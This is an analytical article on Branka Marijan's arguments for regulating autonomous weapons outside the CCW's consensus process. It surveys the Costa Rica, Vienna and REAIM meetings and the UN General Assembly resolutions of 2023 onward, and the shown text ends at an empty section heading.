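# Branka Marijan on regulating autonomous weapons through the UN General Assembly and regional conferences

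## Why did Branka Marijan look beyond the Geneva weapons talks?

Branka Marijan is a senior researcher at Project Ploughshares, the peace research institute of the Canadian Council of Churches, where she leads research on the military and security implications of emerging technologies. Much of her work concerns autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states, but by late 2023 they had still not agreed on a legally binding treaty or protocol. Marijan wrote then that the CCW had run its course as a forum for the subject. In the same article she surveyed other places where states had begun to address it, including the UN General Assembly, a regional meeting in Costa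 Rica and a summit in The Hague.

*Branka Marijan*, her profile page at the University of Toronto's Munk School, lists a doctorate from the Balsillie School of International Affairs and research on post-conflict societies. She lectures at the Munk School and is a senior fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank for which she wrote *Trust by Design?*, a paper on military uses of AI. In March 2022 she wrote that she had been following these weapons and attending the UN discussions for more than seven years, and The Verge reported in May 2026 that she was at the CCW in November 2017. She supports a ban, as the title of Marijan (2021), *Canada’s efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*, makes clear. Project Ploughshares joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that lobbies for a treaty, in 2015.

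### The weapons in question

The definition above is close to the one in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an advocacy paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Marijan's own wording is a little looser. In *AI-Influenced Weapons Need Better Regulation*, an essay for Scientific American, Marijan (2022) described weapons programmed to find a class of targets and then attack a particular person or object within it, "with little human control over the decisions that are made." Because this wording allows for some human control, it could cover a weapon whose operator watches a screen and rarely steps in, which the stricter definition could exclude.

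Some real weapons fall on that boundary. On 1 June 2025, 117 Ukrainian drones struck Russian airbases in an attack that Marijan discussed later that year. Humans had chosen the targets, but if jamming cut a drone's link to its operator after it had locked on, the drone could finish the attack by itself. It would then apply force on its own to a target that humans had selected. Marijan had already pointed out in the 2022 essay that a few lines of code and new sensors can determine whether a system works autonomously or under human control, so a rule that bans a type of hardware would miss much of what matters.

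She also rejects the main argument for building such weapons, that their precision would spare civilians. In *Overcoming the Challenges of Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Marijan told an interviewer that precision does not make up for a lack of care or settle whether a target was legitimate in the first place. Delegates in Geneva debated the same issue in July 2022. Russia, India and the United States argued that autonomous weapons can reduce civilian casualties, and Russia added that machines cannot panic. Cuba replied that panic in a human may be a good thing.

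### How the CCW works, and how one state can stop it

The CCW restricts weapons that states regard as excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its separate protocols deal with particular weapons, such as landmines, and new rules on autonomous weapons would take the form of another protocol. The member states meet every year and hold a larger review conference roughly every five years. Between these meetings, the Group of Governmental Experts (the group of experts) does the detailed work. The name is slightly misleading because its members are government delegations, though campaigners and the Red Cross attend and speak.

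The group cannot adopt a treaty. The member states give it a mandate, and it holds discussions, then drafts and adopts a report. The report goes back to the member states, who decide what to do next and write the next mandate. The CCW works by consensus at each step, which a 2005 UN legal opinion defined as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority." One state can therefore hold up a new protocol, an agenda, a paragraph in a report or a decision on the number of meeting days.

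In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its diplomats refused to adopt the meeting's agenda, saying that sanctions kept their colleagues from travelling to Geneva. *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, reports that as a result delegates spent two of the five days on procedure and the other three in closed informal sessions with no procedural standing. In July Russia asked for the group's report to state that nobody had objected to the informal format. It also tried to stop non-governmental organisations from commenting on the draft. Germany proposed 20 days of meetings for 2023. Most states agreed, but Russia and a few others dissented, and the group left the matter open.

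The talks had started more hopefully. The CCW's members decided in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts the next year, and they set up the group of experts in 2016, according to Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2026), published by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. In 2019 the member states endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirm that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Another principle describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the issue. The principles have no legal force, and Human Rights Watch seems to have given them little weight, writing in 2022 that the talks had failed to produce "even voluntary commitments." In 2021 the group could not agree on a substantive report, and its Belgian chair issued the draft as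 a summary under his own name. Klare (2022) reported in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that the sixth review conference that December also ended without binding controls. The conference told the group to "consider proposals" for another year. In 2023 the member states adopted the present mandate, which requires the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by 2026.

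Human Rights Watch names Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as opponents of a binding protocol at the 2021 review conference. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says Russia, India and Cuba blocked the group's report that same year. Cuba's inclusion is odd, given that it rebuked Russia the following summer, and suggests that the veto does not serve only the states that build these weapons. On the last day of the review conference, Switzerland and 15 other states warned against abuse of the consensus practice but did not ask to abolish it.

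### Marijan's case that the forum is exhausted

Marijan had already expressed doubts about Geneva in her Scientific American essay of March 2022, written just after the session that Russia stalled. She called the discussion so far much too slow and asked that the next gathering of "the U.N. or another group" deal with the problem quickly, without specifying the other group. She wrote that the United States, India and Israel were also fighting regulation. Project Ploughshares' *Future Warfare and Civilian Protection*, the notice for a lecture she gave at Leiden University in February 2023, advertised a "multi-layered governance approach" with an international agreement as one layer. In the published excerpt, *Military AI and civilian protection*, Marijan (2023) observed that states had no common framework on which systems they permit or who answers for the effects.

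Marijan reached a firm verdict that winter in *A first-ever resolution on autonomous weapons*, published in Project Ploughshares' quarterly, *The Ploughshares Monitor* (2023), and prompted by a vote in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. She wrote that the CCW "has run its course because of its inability to make consensus work", and also cited the opposition of key states, such as Russia.

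Human Rights Watch had used the phrase a year earlier in a chapter titled "Why the CCW Has Run Its Course". Besides the problems Marijan described, the chapter cited the lack of deadlines and the attempts to shut out civil society. Human Rights Watch also went further in its demands, calling on states to leave the Geneva talks and negotiate a treaty elsewhere, by majority vote and to a fixed deadline. Marijan expected more resolutions and hoped for concrete political commitments and "ideally a legally binding treaty". She urged middle powers, Canada above all, to follow Austria's example and lead, but did not say where the treaty should be negotiated.

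Marijan's two reasons, the CCW's consensus rule and Russia's opposition, have different consequences. States that meet outside the CCW can choose another rule, but Russia would still be opposed. Marijan seems aware of this, because in the same article for Project Ploughshares she judged a comprehensive binding instrument unlikely as long as China would accept regulation only on its own terms, which a change of venue would not alter. Moving the talks therefore avoids the veto, but the states with the most advanced weapons could still reject the result.

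Marijan thought the Geneva talks had been useful. In 2023 she wrote that experts who addressed the CCW had given member states important insights into a technology that grew more significant as the talks went on. Two years later, in Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, she called the CCW an "incubator" for the two-tier approach, the proposal to prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. The record supports that description. By July 2022 eight states had put forward a draft protocol that combined prohibitions with regulations, seven European states had submitted a paper along similar lines, and Human Rights Watch, a critic of the forum, found that most CCW members backed some version of the idea.

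In that later article, from winter 2025, Marijan is slightly more cautious about the forum and more pessimistic about everything else. She writes that the CCW has now "likely exhausted its usefulness." Consensus gives every delegation a veto, she argues, which Russia uses eagerly while other powers have "quietly welcomed the cover." She does not name these powers, and the claim is hard to check because a state that lets Russia object need not record its own objection. But it fits what she had written about the United States, India and Israel in 2022. If she is right, a treaty would meet more resistance than the number of open objectors in Geneva suggests.

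Marijan saw three options for 2026. Governments could continue with the CCW, take the subject to another institution inside or outside the UN, or settle for scattered voluntary commitments. She thought none was certain to produce a result. She also thought the talks had lacked political will rather than knowledge. That problem is harder to fix than the one identified in 2023, because changing the voting rule would not solve it.

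### The routes out of a consensus forum

States have left consensus forums before to write weapons treaties. They have either organised their own negotiations outside the UN, in a stand-alone process, or asked the General Assembly to convene negotiations.

The landmine treaty, completed in 14 months, set the pattern for the first. In the mid-1990s a CCW review conference produced only an amended landmine protocol that fell well short of a ban. In October 1996, 75 states that wanted more met in Ottawa, and Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. A core group of governments led the work at meetings in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels, and the final negotiation took place in Oslo in September 1997. Only states that signed a declaration committing them to conclude a treaty by the end of the year could take full part in Oslo,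 while others could attend as observers. Substantive changes to the draft needed a two-thirds majority, though the negotiators never had to use the rule.

Norway used the same approach for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area. The CCW has no protocol on them, although Marijan writes in passing in the 2025 article for Project Ploughshares that it does. The separate treaty exists because several states refused to negotiate a protocol at the review conference of 2006. Norway announced its own process on the last day of that conference. The organisers again required a declaration for entry and adopted a two-thirds rule. The core group kept control of the draft and incorporated suggestions after each meeting, rather than printing every rival wording in brackets as UN negotiators do. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted the convention without a vote.

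States negotiated the nuclear weapons ban treaty through the General Assembly. Norway, Mexico and Austria first hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. In 2015, after a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had ended without consensus, 138 states voted in the Assembly to set up a working group, which recommended a treaty. In 2016 a further resolution, with 123 votes in favour, convened a conference to negotiate one. Any UN member could attend without signing a declaration. The conference made decisions by two-thirds majority and adopted the treaty in July 2017 with one vote against and one abstention. Under a consensus rule, the single vote against would have blocked it. Civil society had less access than in the stand-alone processes, where campaigners had taken part almost as equals. In New York, even the Red Cross was shut out of the closing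 talks on the text.

The General Assembly appeals as a forum for discussing autonomous weapons largely because every UN member can attend, whereas about a third of them do not belong to the CCW. In *Remarks by Ambassador Kmentt at the ASEAN Regional Forum*, Kmentt (2026), speaking as Austria's ambassador, argued that Assembly meetings "democratize" the discussion, because these weapons will be cheap, spread easily and affect countries that never had a seat at the Geneva talks.

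A treaty negotiated through either route binds only the states that join it. The General Assembly can call a conference by resolution, but it cannot impose the resulting treaty. China, Russia and the United States have stayed out of both the landmine and cluster munition treaties, and the nuclear-armed states declined to attend the negotiations on the nuclear ban. States that join can also leave. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were withdrawing from the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

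Supporters of these treaties answer that the treaties also change the conduct of states that never signed. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* argues that they did this by creating strong norms. Human Rights Watch offered some evidence for this in 2022, when it reported that cluster munitions were going out of service in many of the 47 countries that had stocks but had not joined the treaty banning them.

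Marijan is less sure that the precedent applies. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots built on the landmine campaign, she wrote in 2025, but "the audience, and the issues, are far more challenging this time." Autonomy is now built into sensors, drones, command networks and the software that helps officers choose targets, and few governments are ready to ban technology they increasingly see as the future of warfare. Members of the landmine treaty could show they had complied by destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. It is much less clear what a government would have to destroy to show that a drone it still flies by remote control can no longer choose its own targets.

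## What did the conferences in Costa Rica, Vienna and elsewhere achieve?

The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions went through a series of conferences until governments were negotiating a treaty. Since 2023 governments have held similar conferences on autonomous weapons. Those described here produced declarations, most of them in favour of a treaty, but did not open negotiations. A separate series of summits, started by the Netherlands and South Korea, covers military AI in general and produces voluntary commitments. Marijan took part in the first summit and left more worried than when she arrived.

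### Costa Rica and the Belén Communiqué

Costa Rica has no army, and in 2021 its government launched a national campaign against autonomous weapons. On 23 and 24 February 2023, the government and a local foundation, FUNPADEM, held the first intergovernmental conference on these weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. According to Project Ploughshares' advance notice, *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the hosts wanted to revive the debate and so help the CCW talks in Geneva and those in other forums.

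In Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch list 13 observer states, including Austria, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. The UN's disarmament chief and the president of the Red Cross spoke in favour of a treaty.

The Costa Rica conference ended with the Belén Communiqué, which 33 states backed, according to The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica agrees on the need to regulate autonomous weapons*. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* reports only 29 participating countries from the region, so at least four governments seem to have backed the text without attending. The 33 states promised to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" with both prohibitions and regulations, known as the two-tier approach. They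 also called it "paramount" to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, a standard that states define in different ways.

The 33 states set no date or venue for negotiations and gave nobody a mandate to begin them. The communiqué refers only to the CCW and "other multilateral fora", although Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago said at the conference that they would welcome action in the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council.

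In *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), the British disarmament group Article 36 acknowledged the lack of a roadmap but welcomed the communiqué for two reasons. It brought in Caribbean states that do not belong to the CCW and so had no voice in Geneva, and it made political work outside the CCW normal. The second claim was a hope when Article 36 made it, days after the conference, but the number of regional meetings over the next 14 months supports it.

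Marijan discussed the Costa Rica conference briefly in her winter 2023 article for Project Ploughshares. She connected it with smaller states' worry about an AI arms race "over which they have little control". She wrote that the region wanted a treaty to prohibit systems that function outside human control, which is correct but leaves out the regulations the region also wanted. She thought the conference and the year's other meetings had helped prepare the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

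### The regional statements that followed

The Ibero-American Summit, which brings Latin American governments together with Spain, Portugal and Andorra, issued a special declaration in March 2023 on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons. The Costa Rica conference had the same theme. Ethik und Militär's *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* cites the declaration as evidence of growing support for binding rules. The Organization of American States and two Central American bodies also adopted texts that year, according to a speech published as ICRC's *Regulating autonomous weapons*.

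On 6 September 2023, members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a declaration in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023) quotes the two prohibitions they asked for. The first would ban unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that can use force without meaningful human control. The second would ban autonomous weapons designed or used against people, and regulations would cover everything else. The second ban is stricter because it would apply even if an operator had the weapon under control. It would prohibit systems that target soldiers but could allow those that attack only vehicles or missiles.

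The idea then spread beyond the Americas. Saferworld's *AI and autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records a meeting of Indo-Pacific countries in the Philippines in December 2023 and a conference that Sierra Leone convened for the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in April 2024. In the conference's Freetown Communiqué, the ECOWAS members expressed concern about deadly force without the meaningful human control needed to uphold legal and ethical obligations.

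Fewer governments backed the declarations than the number of declarations suggests. The Caribbean states that met in Port of Spain, for instance, came from the region that had already backed the Belén Communiqué. West African states did add new support. But the Belén, CARICOM and Freetown texts all depend on "meaningful human control", and governments can agree on that phrase more easily than on what it means.

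Marijan examined the phrase "meaningful human control" in the winter 2024 issue of Project Ploughshares' quarterly. Richard Moyes, the director of Article 36, coined the phrase and later refined it with the researcher Heather Roff. They argue that such control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, a user who has accurate information and can intervene in time, and someone who is accountable for the result.

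Marijan reports that Roff has since become uneasy about how others use the term. Roff thinks it now implies a degree of physical control that nobody expects, or could achieve, over weapons in general. Roff fears that people will therefore prefer older weapons that do more harm, simply because a human pushes the button. If one of the people who developed the standard finds it confused, negotiators would have much left to settle.

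### The Vienna conference

Austria held a much larger conference, titled "Humanity at the Crossroads", in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. The more than 1,000 participants included officials from 144 states, and Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* (2024) describes it as the biggest gathering on the subject outside the UN. States that had resisted a treaty also attended, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) lists statements by the United States, China and Russia.

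The Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, chaired the conference. In his closing summary, he reported a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach, whose prohibitions would cover weapons that are ethically unacceptable or cannot be used in accordance with international law. He called the targeting of people a very pressing ethical issue. He also warned that weapons built for speed may leave no room for meaningful human control, and that machines reacting to one another could escalate a conflict. AFP's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* (2024) quotes the summary's description of the present as "our generation's 'Oppenheimer moment'".

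The summary has no legal force, and the delegations did not negotiate it. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), Alexander Kmentt, then Austria's director of disarmament, had said at the center beforehand that there would be no negotiated outcome document, only the chair's summary of the discussions. The programme published by Austria's Foreign Ministry (2024) adds that Austria would submit the summary as input for a report by the UN secretary-general. Without negotiation, no delegation could block or weaken the text, but the "strong convergence" is therefore Schallenberg's judgement and commits none of the 144 states to anything.

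The conference did not settle where a treaty should be negotiated. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, reported that most states represented, including Austria, Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan and South Africa, supported negotiating a binding instrument. Most participants also seemed to him to favour leaving the CCW, preferably for the General Assembly. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States still considered the CCW the best place for further discussion.

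Klare's "most" should be read with some caution. The list of statements includes only 56 delegations, fewer than half of the governments present, though ministers from a few other countries spoke on panels. The unlisted governments' attendance shows interest in the subject but is weak evidence that they want a treaty, let alone one negotiated outside Geneva. Two days after the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024) urged concerned governments to start negotiations quickly. The title fairly describes the states that spoke in favour of a treaty, but it omits the split over where to negotiate one.

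Canada's position is awkward for Marijan's strategy. She had singled it out a few months before the Vienna conference as the middle power that should follow Austria's example, but in Vienna it sided with the United States and the United Kingdom on the choice of forum. Middle powers do not form a bloc on this question, and a close US ally may have less freedom to lead than Austria, which belongs to no military alliance.

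Marijan is not on the list of speakers in Vienna, and she does not mention the conference in her winter 2024 article. She does write there that whatever term states settle on, "the end product must be a legally binding agreement or treaty" with prohibitions and regulations.

Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, then a research intern at the VCDNP, disagreed with the strategy behind the conference. He thought the organisers wanted to push states to break with discussions that had moved too slowly. VCDNP's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference* (2024) summarises his objection that a strict treaty written without the hesitant states could wreck the existing talks and still have little practical effect. He proposed combining a lenient binding treaty with stricter voluntary measures, and conceded that even this might fail. Marijan's demand for prohibitions would be hard to fit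 into a lenient treaty, but her view that China's terms make a comprehensive instrument unlikely gives his objection some support.

### The summits on military AI

A week before the Costa Rica conference, the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The REAIM summits cover far more than autonomous weapons. Marijan thought this was useful, because the UN discussions had somewhat neglected other uses of AI, such as battlefield decision-making and war-gaming.

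She created and moderated a panel there called "Known Unknowns and Military AI", and described the experience in Project Ploughshares' *Q&A* (2023). She found the summit "spectacular" as an event and recommended the Dutch preparations, which included meetings in other countries, as a model for Canada. She was much less happy with the content. She had expected broad agreement that several layers of governance were needed, but heard "nice commitments with no specific solutions or roadmap." Some scenarios in the plenary sessions seemed to her to treat AI that selects and attacks targets as inevitable, and even to imply that ignoring the option would be irresponsible.

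Two documents came out of the summit in The Hague. Marijan counted 57 states, including China, that agreed to the summit's Call to Action, and the Dutch government's list also has 57. Those states warned that premature adoption of AI could cause unintended harm, but also that adopting it too slowly could put a military at a disadvantage. The United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on the same day, and released a later version that November. The State Department described the original proposal as non-binding guidelines on best practice. Marijan judged that both documents "lack substance", because voluntary measures did not address the concern about harmful technology reaching the battlefield.

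The US declaration asks military personnel to exercise "appropriate care" when they develop and use AI. In 2024, Marijan made her criticism more specific, calling this and similar terms vague and saying the declaration sets no specific requirements for putting them into practice. She argued that the US avoids "meaningful human control" partly because it fears scrutiny of weapons it already has, and partly because human checks could slow its forces down against China.

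But she did not dismiss the declaration. Canada and Portugal were leading a working group to clarify "appropriate care", and Marijan discussed a proposal by the Canadian legal scholar Leah West that commanders should hold back a system that might violate the laws of war, even when this puts their own forces at greater risk. Marijan wanted to go further and limit which decisions militaries may hand over to autonomous weapons. The voluntary process could therefore help work out what control means in practice, though Marijan did not think it could replace a treaty.

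### "Preaching to allies"

Marijan expressed doubts about these summits in winter 2023, when she thought it possible that "these efforts will become little more than preaching to allies." Russia had not attended the summit in The Hague, and China, despite joining the Call to Action, was not enthusiastic about regulation. She also thought neither country was likely to join the US declaration.

Russia's absence from the summits was partly the hosts' decision. The Korea Times (2024) reported that Russia was not invited to the second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, or to the first. Yet Russia was an observer in Costa Rica and spoke in Vienna. One of the main opponents of a ban therefore attended conferences that promoted one, but not the summits that promoted only voluntary restraint.

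The Seoul summit bore out part of the warning. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) counted 96 countries present. According to South Korea's Foreign Ministry (2024), 61 states supported the outcome document, the Blueprint for Action. The United States and Canada endorsed it, but China, which had joined the first text, did not. China did attend, however, and Carnegie Council (2024) pointed out that REAIM was one of the few places where Chinese and American officials met to discuss military AI. Such meetings are a good reason to value the summits, and a count of signatures doesn't measure them.

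The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, went worse. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported for Reuters that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the outcome document, Pathways to Action, and that neither the United States nor China did. Waldersee also wrote that China had stayed out in 2023, but Marijan and *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, both say it joined that year.

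More governments signed later. RSIS counted 40 signatories by late February, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. Of those, 24 are NATO members, and Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea also have defence treaties with the United States. That is close to the audience Marijan had predicted, although Ghana, Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal signed too. She had warned that rivals would not listen, but had not predicted that the United States, the most powerful of the allies, would drop out by 2026.

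Few of the states that want a treaty are on the Spanish list. Of the 29 Latin American and Caribbean countries named as participants in Costa Rica, only Chile, Ecuador and Panama appear on it. Costa Rica, Brazil and Mexico do not. Some of the missing countries may not have attended the summit, so their absence doesn't necessarily mean that they rejected the text. But the two sets of meetings have not built a single coalition that could move from voluntary commitments to a treaty.

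The document that so many governments declined to sign, published by Spain's Foreign Ministry as *REAIM Pathways to Action*, is mild. Its signatories "invite" states, companies and others to test systems properly, train their operators and keep records that allow attacks to be investigated. They ask that AI support human judgement rather than replace it, but they prohibit no weapon. They also left out a recommendation from REAIM's own expert commission for a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Marijan had stayed in touch with that commission's work, and Project Ploughshares' *GC REAIM Symposium* (2025) announced that she would present at the commission's meeting in The Hague in June 2025.

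Delegates in A Coruña told Reuters that the poor result was partly due to tension between the United States and its European allies, which had made some governments wary of any joint statement. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said that some were also uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. If Afina is right, Hoppenbrouwers' compromise is less likely to work, because it relies on hesitant states accepting strict measures as long as they are voluntary. The transatlantic dispute makes it hard to tell how much the content mattered, but the statement in Spain failed to win over the United States or China even though it was not legally binding.

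## What did the UN General Assembly resolutions change?

The General Assembly could offer treaty supporters a recorded vote open to every UN member, which the regional conferences and the REAIM summits could not. It adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, each with more than 150 votes in favour, and a fourth came to a vote in autumn 2026. The resolutions put the subject on the Assembly's agenda and led to a report on states' views and a two-day meeting in New York. They did not open treaty negotiations, and they left the group of experts in Geneva to draft any agreement. Marijan analysed the first vote in late 2023 and thought it left the main dispute unresolved.

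### The call for a treaty by 2026

In October 2022, 70 states called for more work on autonomous weapons in a joint statement at the General Assembly. In her winter 2023 article for Project Ploughshares, Marijan described the statement as a reaction to the stagnation in Geneva. She noted that the states came from several regions and included South Korea, the United States and the United Kingdom. The United States and the United Kingdom had opposed a binding protocol in Geneva ten months earlier, so joining the statement did not mean supporting a treaty.

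The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went further in July 2023, when he asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 in a policy brief called *A New Agenda for Peace*. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) records that he repeated the request on 5 October 2023 in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

In his 2024 report to the Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, UN Secretary-General Guterres again called for a treaty to prohibit systems that "function without human control or oversight" and cannot be used lawfully in war, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons.

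Because "and" joins the two conditions, the ban, read literally, would cover only weapons that meet both. A weapon that nobody supervises would fall outside it if its user could still comply with the law. Many of the states that sent Guterres their views wanted to ban each kind separately. He also called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed", but his sentence on the treaty does not include the separate ban on weapons that target people that the Caribbean states had requested in Port of Spain.

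Guterres and the Red Cross renewed their warning in August 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Risks Have Intensified'* (2026). In November, Guterres urged the Geneva review conference to move towards negotiations, as Deen (2026) reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. But the conference agreed only to more talks, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

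### The first resolution

A draft resolution on weapons goes first to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, where every UN member can vote, and then to the full Assembly. Austria submitted a draft on autonomous weapons in October 2023 and found 42 co-sponsors. The First Committee approved it on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241 on 22 December, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

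In the resolution, the Assembly stressed the "urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise. It asked Guterres to collect governments' views, invite contributions from the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, and report back within a year. The Assembly also put autonomous weapons on its 2024 agenda so that governments could act on the report.

The official record, UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), shows that delegates also voted separately on 11 paragraphs of the draft. Nobody voted against asking for a report on governments' views, but Belarus, Mali and Russia voted against inviting outside organisations to contribute and against the agenda item. India opposed the resolution as a whole but abstained on its four operative paragraphs, which contain the requests and decisions.

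Russia objected mainly to the forum. Its delegate told the committee that the draft showed an intention to move the discussion to the UN, and called the group of experts in Geneva "the only and best forum". He wanted the work to continue there by consensus and opposed any binding instrument or moratorium. Iran abstained, complaining that the draft left the weapons undefined, brought in human rights and mentioned an event that "intentionally excludes certain member States".

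The 164 supporters disagreed about whether to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States voted in favour, but its delegate said that "the time is not right" to negotiate a binding instrument and that the US would not support a "parallel process" outside the CCW. The US preferred draft articles on how existing law applies, which it had submitted in Geneva in March 2023 with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Canada, the country Marijan most wanted to lead, was already committed to this rival text. Argentina wanted a binding treaty but hoped to add it to the CCW as a protocol.

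Egypt's votes that day suggest one advantage of the Assembly over a stand-alone process. Egypt supported the draft resolution on autonomous weapons but abstained on the drafts about the landmine and cluster munition treaties, partly because states had concluded both treaties outside the UN. That objection, at least, would not apply to an autonomous weapons treaty that came out of the General Assembly.

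### The same vote under two procedures

In the First Committee, a draft passes if more members vote for it than against it, and abstentions do not count. Of the 177 votes on Austria's draft, 8 were abstentions, so the draft needed 85 of the remaining 169. It received 164, or 97 per cent. It would also have met the two-thirds rule that the landmine negotiators adopted, which would have required 113 votes.

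The same text would have failed under the CCW's consensus rule. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, and an objection from either India or Russia, both CCW members, would have been enough to block it. The eight abstentions would have made no difference in either forum, because the General Assembly does not count them and the CCW adopts a text if no government objects.

The comparison assumes that governments would behave the same way in both forums. Russia might have accepted a similar request for a report if the discussion had stayed in Geneva. On 17 November 2023, 16 days after the committee vote, the CCW's members adopted the group of experts' new mandate by consensus. The group was to produce elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so Russia could agree without accepting that the result should be a treaty.

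Russia can block a text in the CCW but not in the General Assembly. However, Austria's draft won its huge majority partly because it proposed so little. The American delegate's speech makes it fairly clear that a draft opening treaty negotiations would have lost at least the United States' vote.

### Marijan's reading of the vote

Marijan wrote about the First Committee's vote before the General Assembly had voted. She considered the result a crucial step but judged that the resolution "does not bridge the divide" between governments that want concrete regulation and those that prefer voluntary measures. She thought the 13 states that voted against it or abstained were a significant group and would play a large role in future resolutions and in regulation.

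Marijan saw Russia's and India's votes against the resolution as consistent with their position in Geneva, where they had opposed new rules because they saw no need for new law. She found the abstentions of China, Israel and Türkiye more interesting. Israel had also spoken against new law, and she described it as a key player in military AI, with sophisticated loitering munitions (drones that circle an area before they strike), drone swarms and new tanks. Türkiye was presenting itself as an exporter of medium-sized drones and loitering munitions. China's abstention fitted her view that it would accept regulation only on its own terms.

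Marijan was right to give these five governments more weight than their number suggests, because a treaty without them would leave out several of the countries investing most heavily in the technology. She also correctly predicted further resolutions.

However, Marijan's reading of the vote leaves out the states that voted in favour. The United States supported the resolution but rejected the treaty that many other supporters wanted. The supporters therefore disagreed with each other as well as with the 13. This strengthens her conclusion, because a government could vote for the resolution without moving any closer to binding rules.

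### The report on states' views

In the summer of 2024, Guterres published the report the Assembly had asked for. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and 33 from the Red Cross and civil society groups. The submissions differed on some basic points, including how to define an autonomous weapon. Several governments objected to the word "lethal" because the harm a weapon does depends on how someone uses it. Several wanted to exclude certain air and missile defence systems that militaries have operated for decades.

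Guterres's report shows weaker support for the General Assembly as a forum than Marijan's argument suggests. He wrote that "many States" supported the two-tier approach and "several States" wanted a new CCW protocol, but only that "the view was expressed" that the General Assembly could begin negotiations. Several states also warned that parallel talks could be counterproductive, though several others saw advantages in more inclusive forums.

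These phrases give no exact numbers, and most UN members sent nothing. Still, they seem to conflict with Klare's impression from Vienna a few weeks earlier that most participants favoured leaving the CCW, preferably for the Assembly. Governments may have been bolder at a conference organised by treaty supporters than in writing to the UN, or Klare may have overestimated how many were ready to leave.

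Guterres repeated his deadline, but he too left the negotiations in the CCW, where a single objection could prevent states from meeting it. He called on the convention's members to complete the group of experts' mandate as soon as possible, and on other states to observe the group's meetings and consider joining the convention. He also encouraged the Assembly to continue its discussions and suggested informal consultations.

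Project Ploughshares also sent an institutional submission, dated 24 May 2024, which does not carry Marijan's name. The institute asked for a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons and on autonomy in nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. It proposed sorting other systems by risk. High-risk systems, such as those that could affect the health and safety of civilians, would need "demonstrable human control in time and space", while voluntary best practices could be enough for low-risk ones. The institute wanted serious negotiations to begin immediately in a forum open to all states parties and to civil society, but did not name a specific forum.

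### The New York consultations

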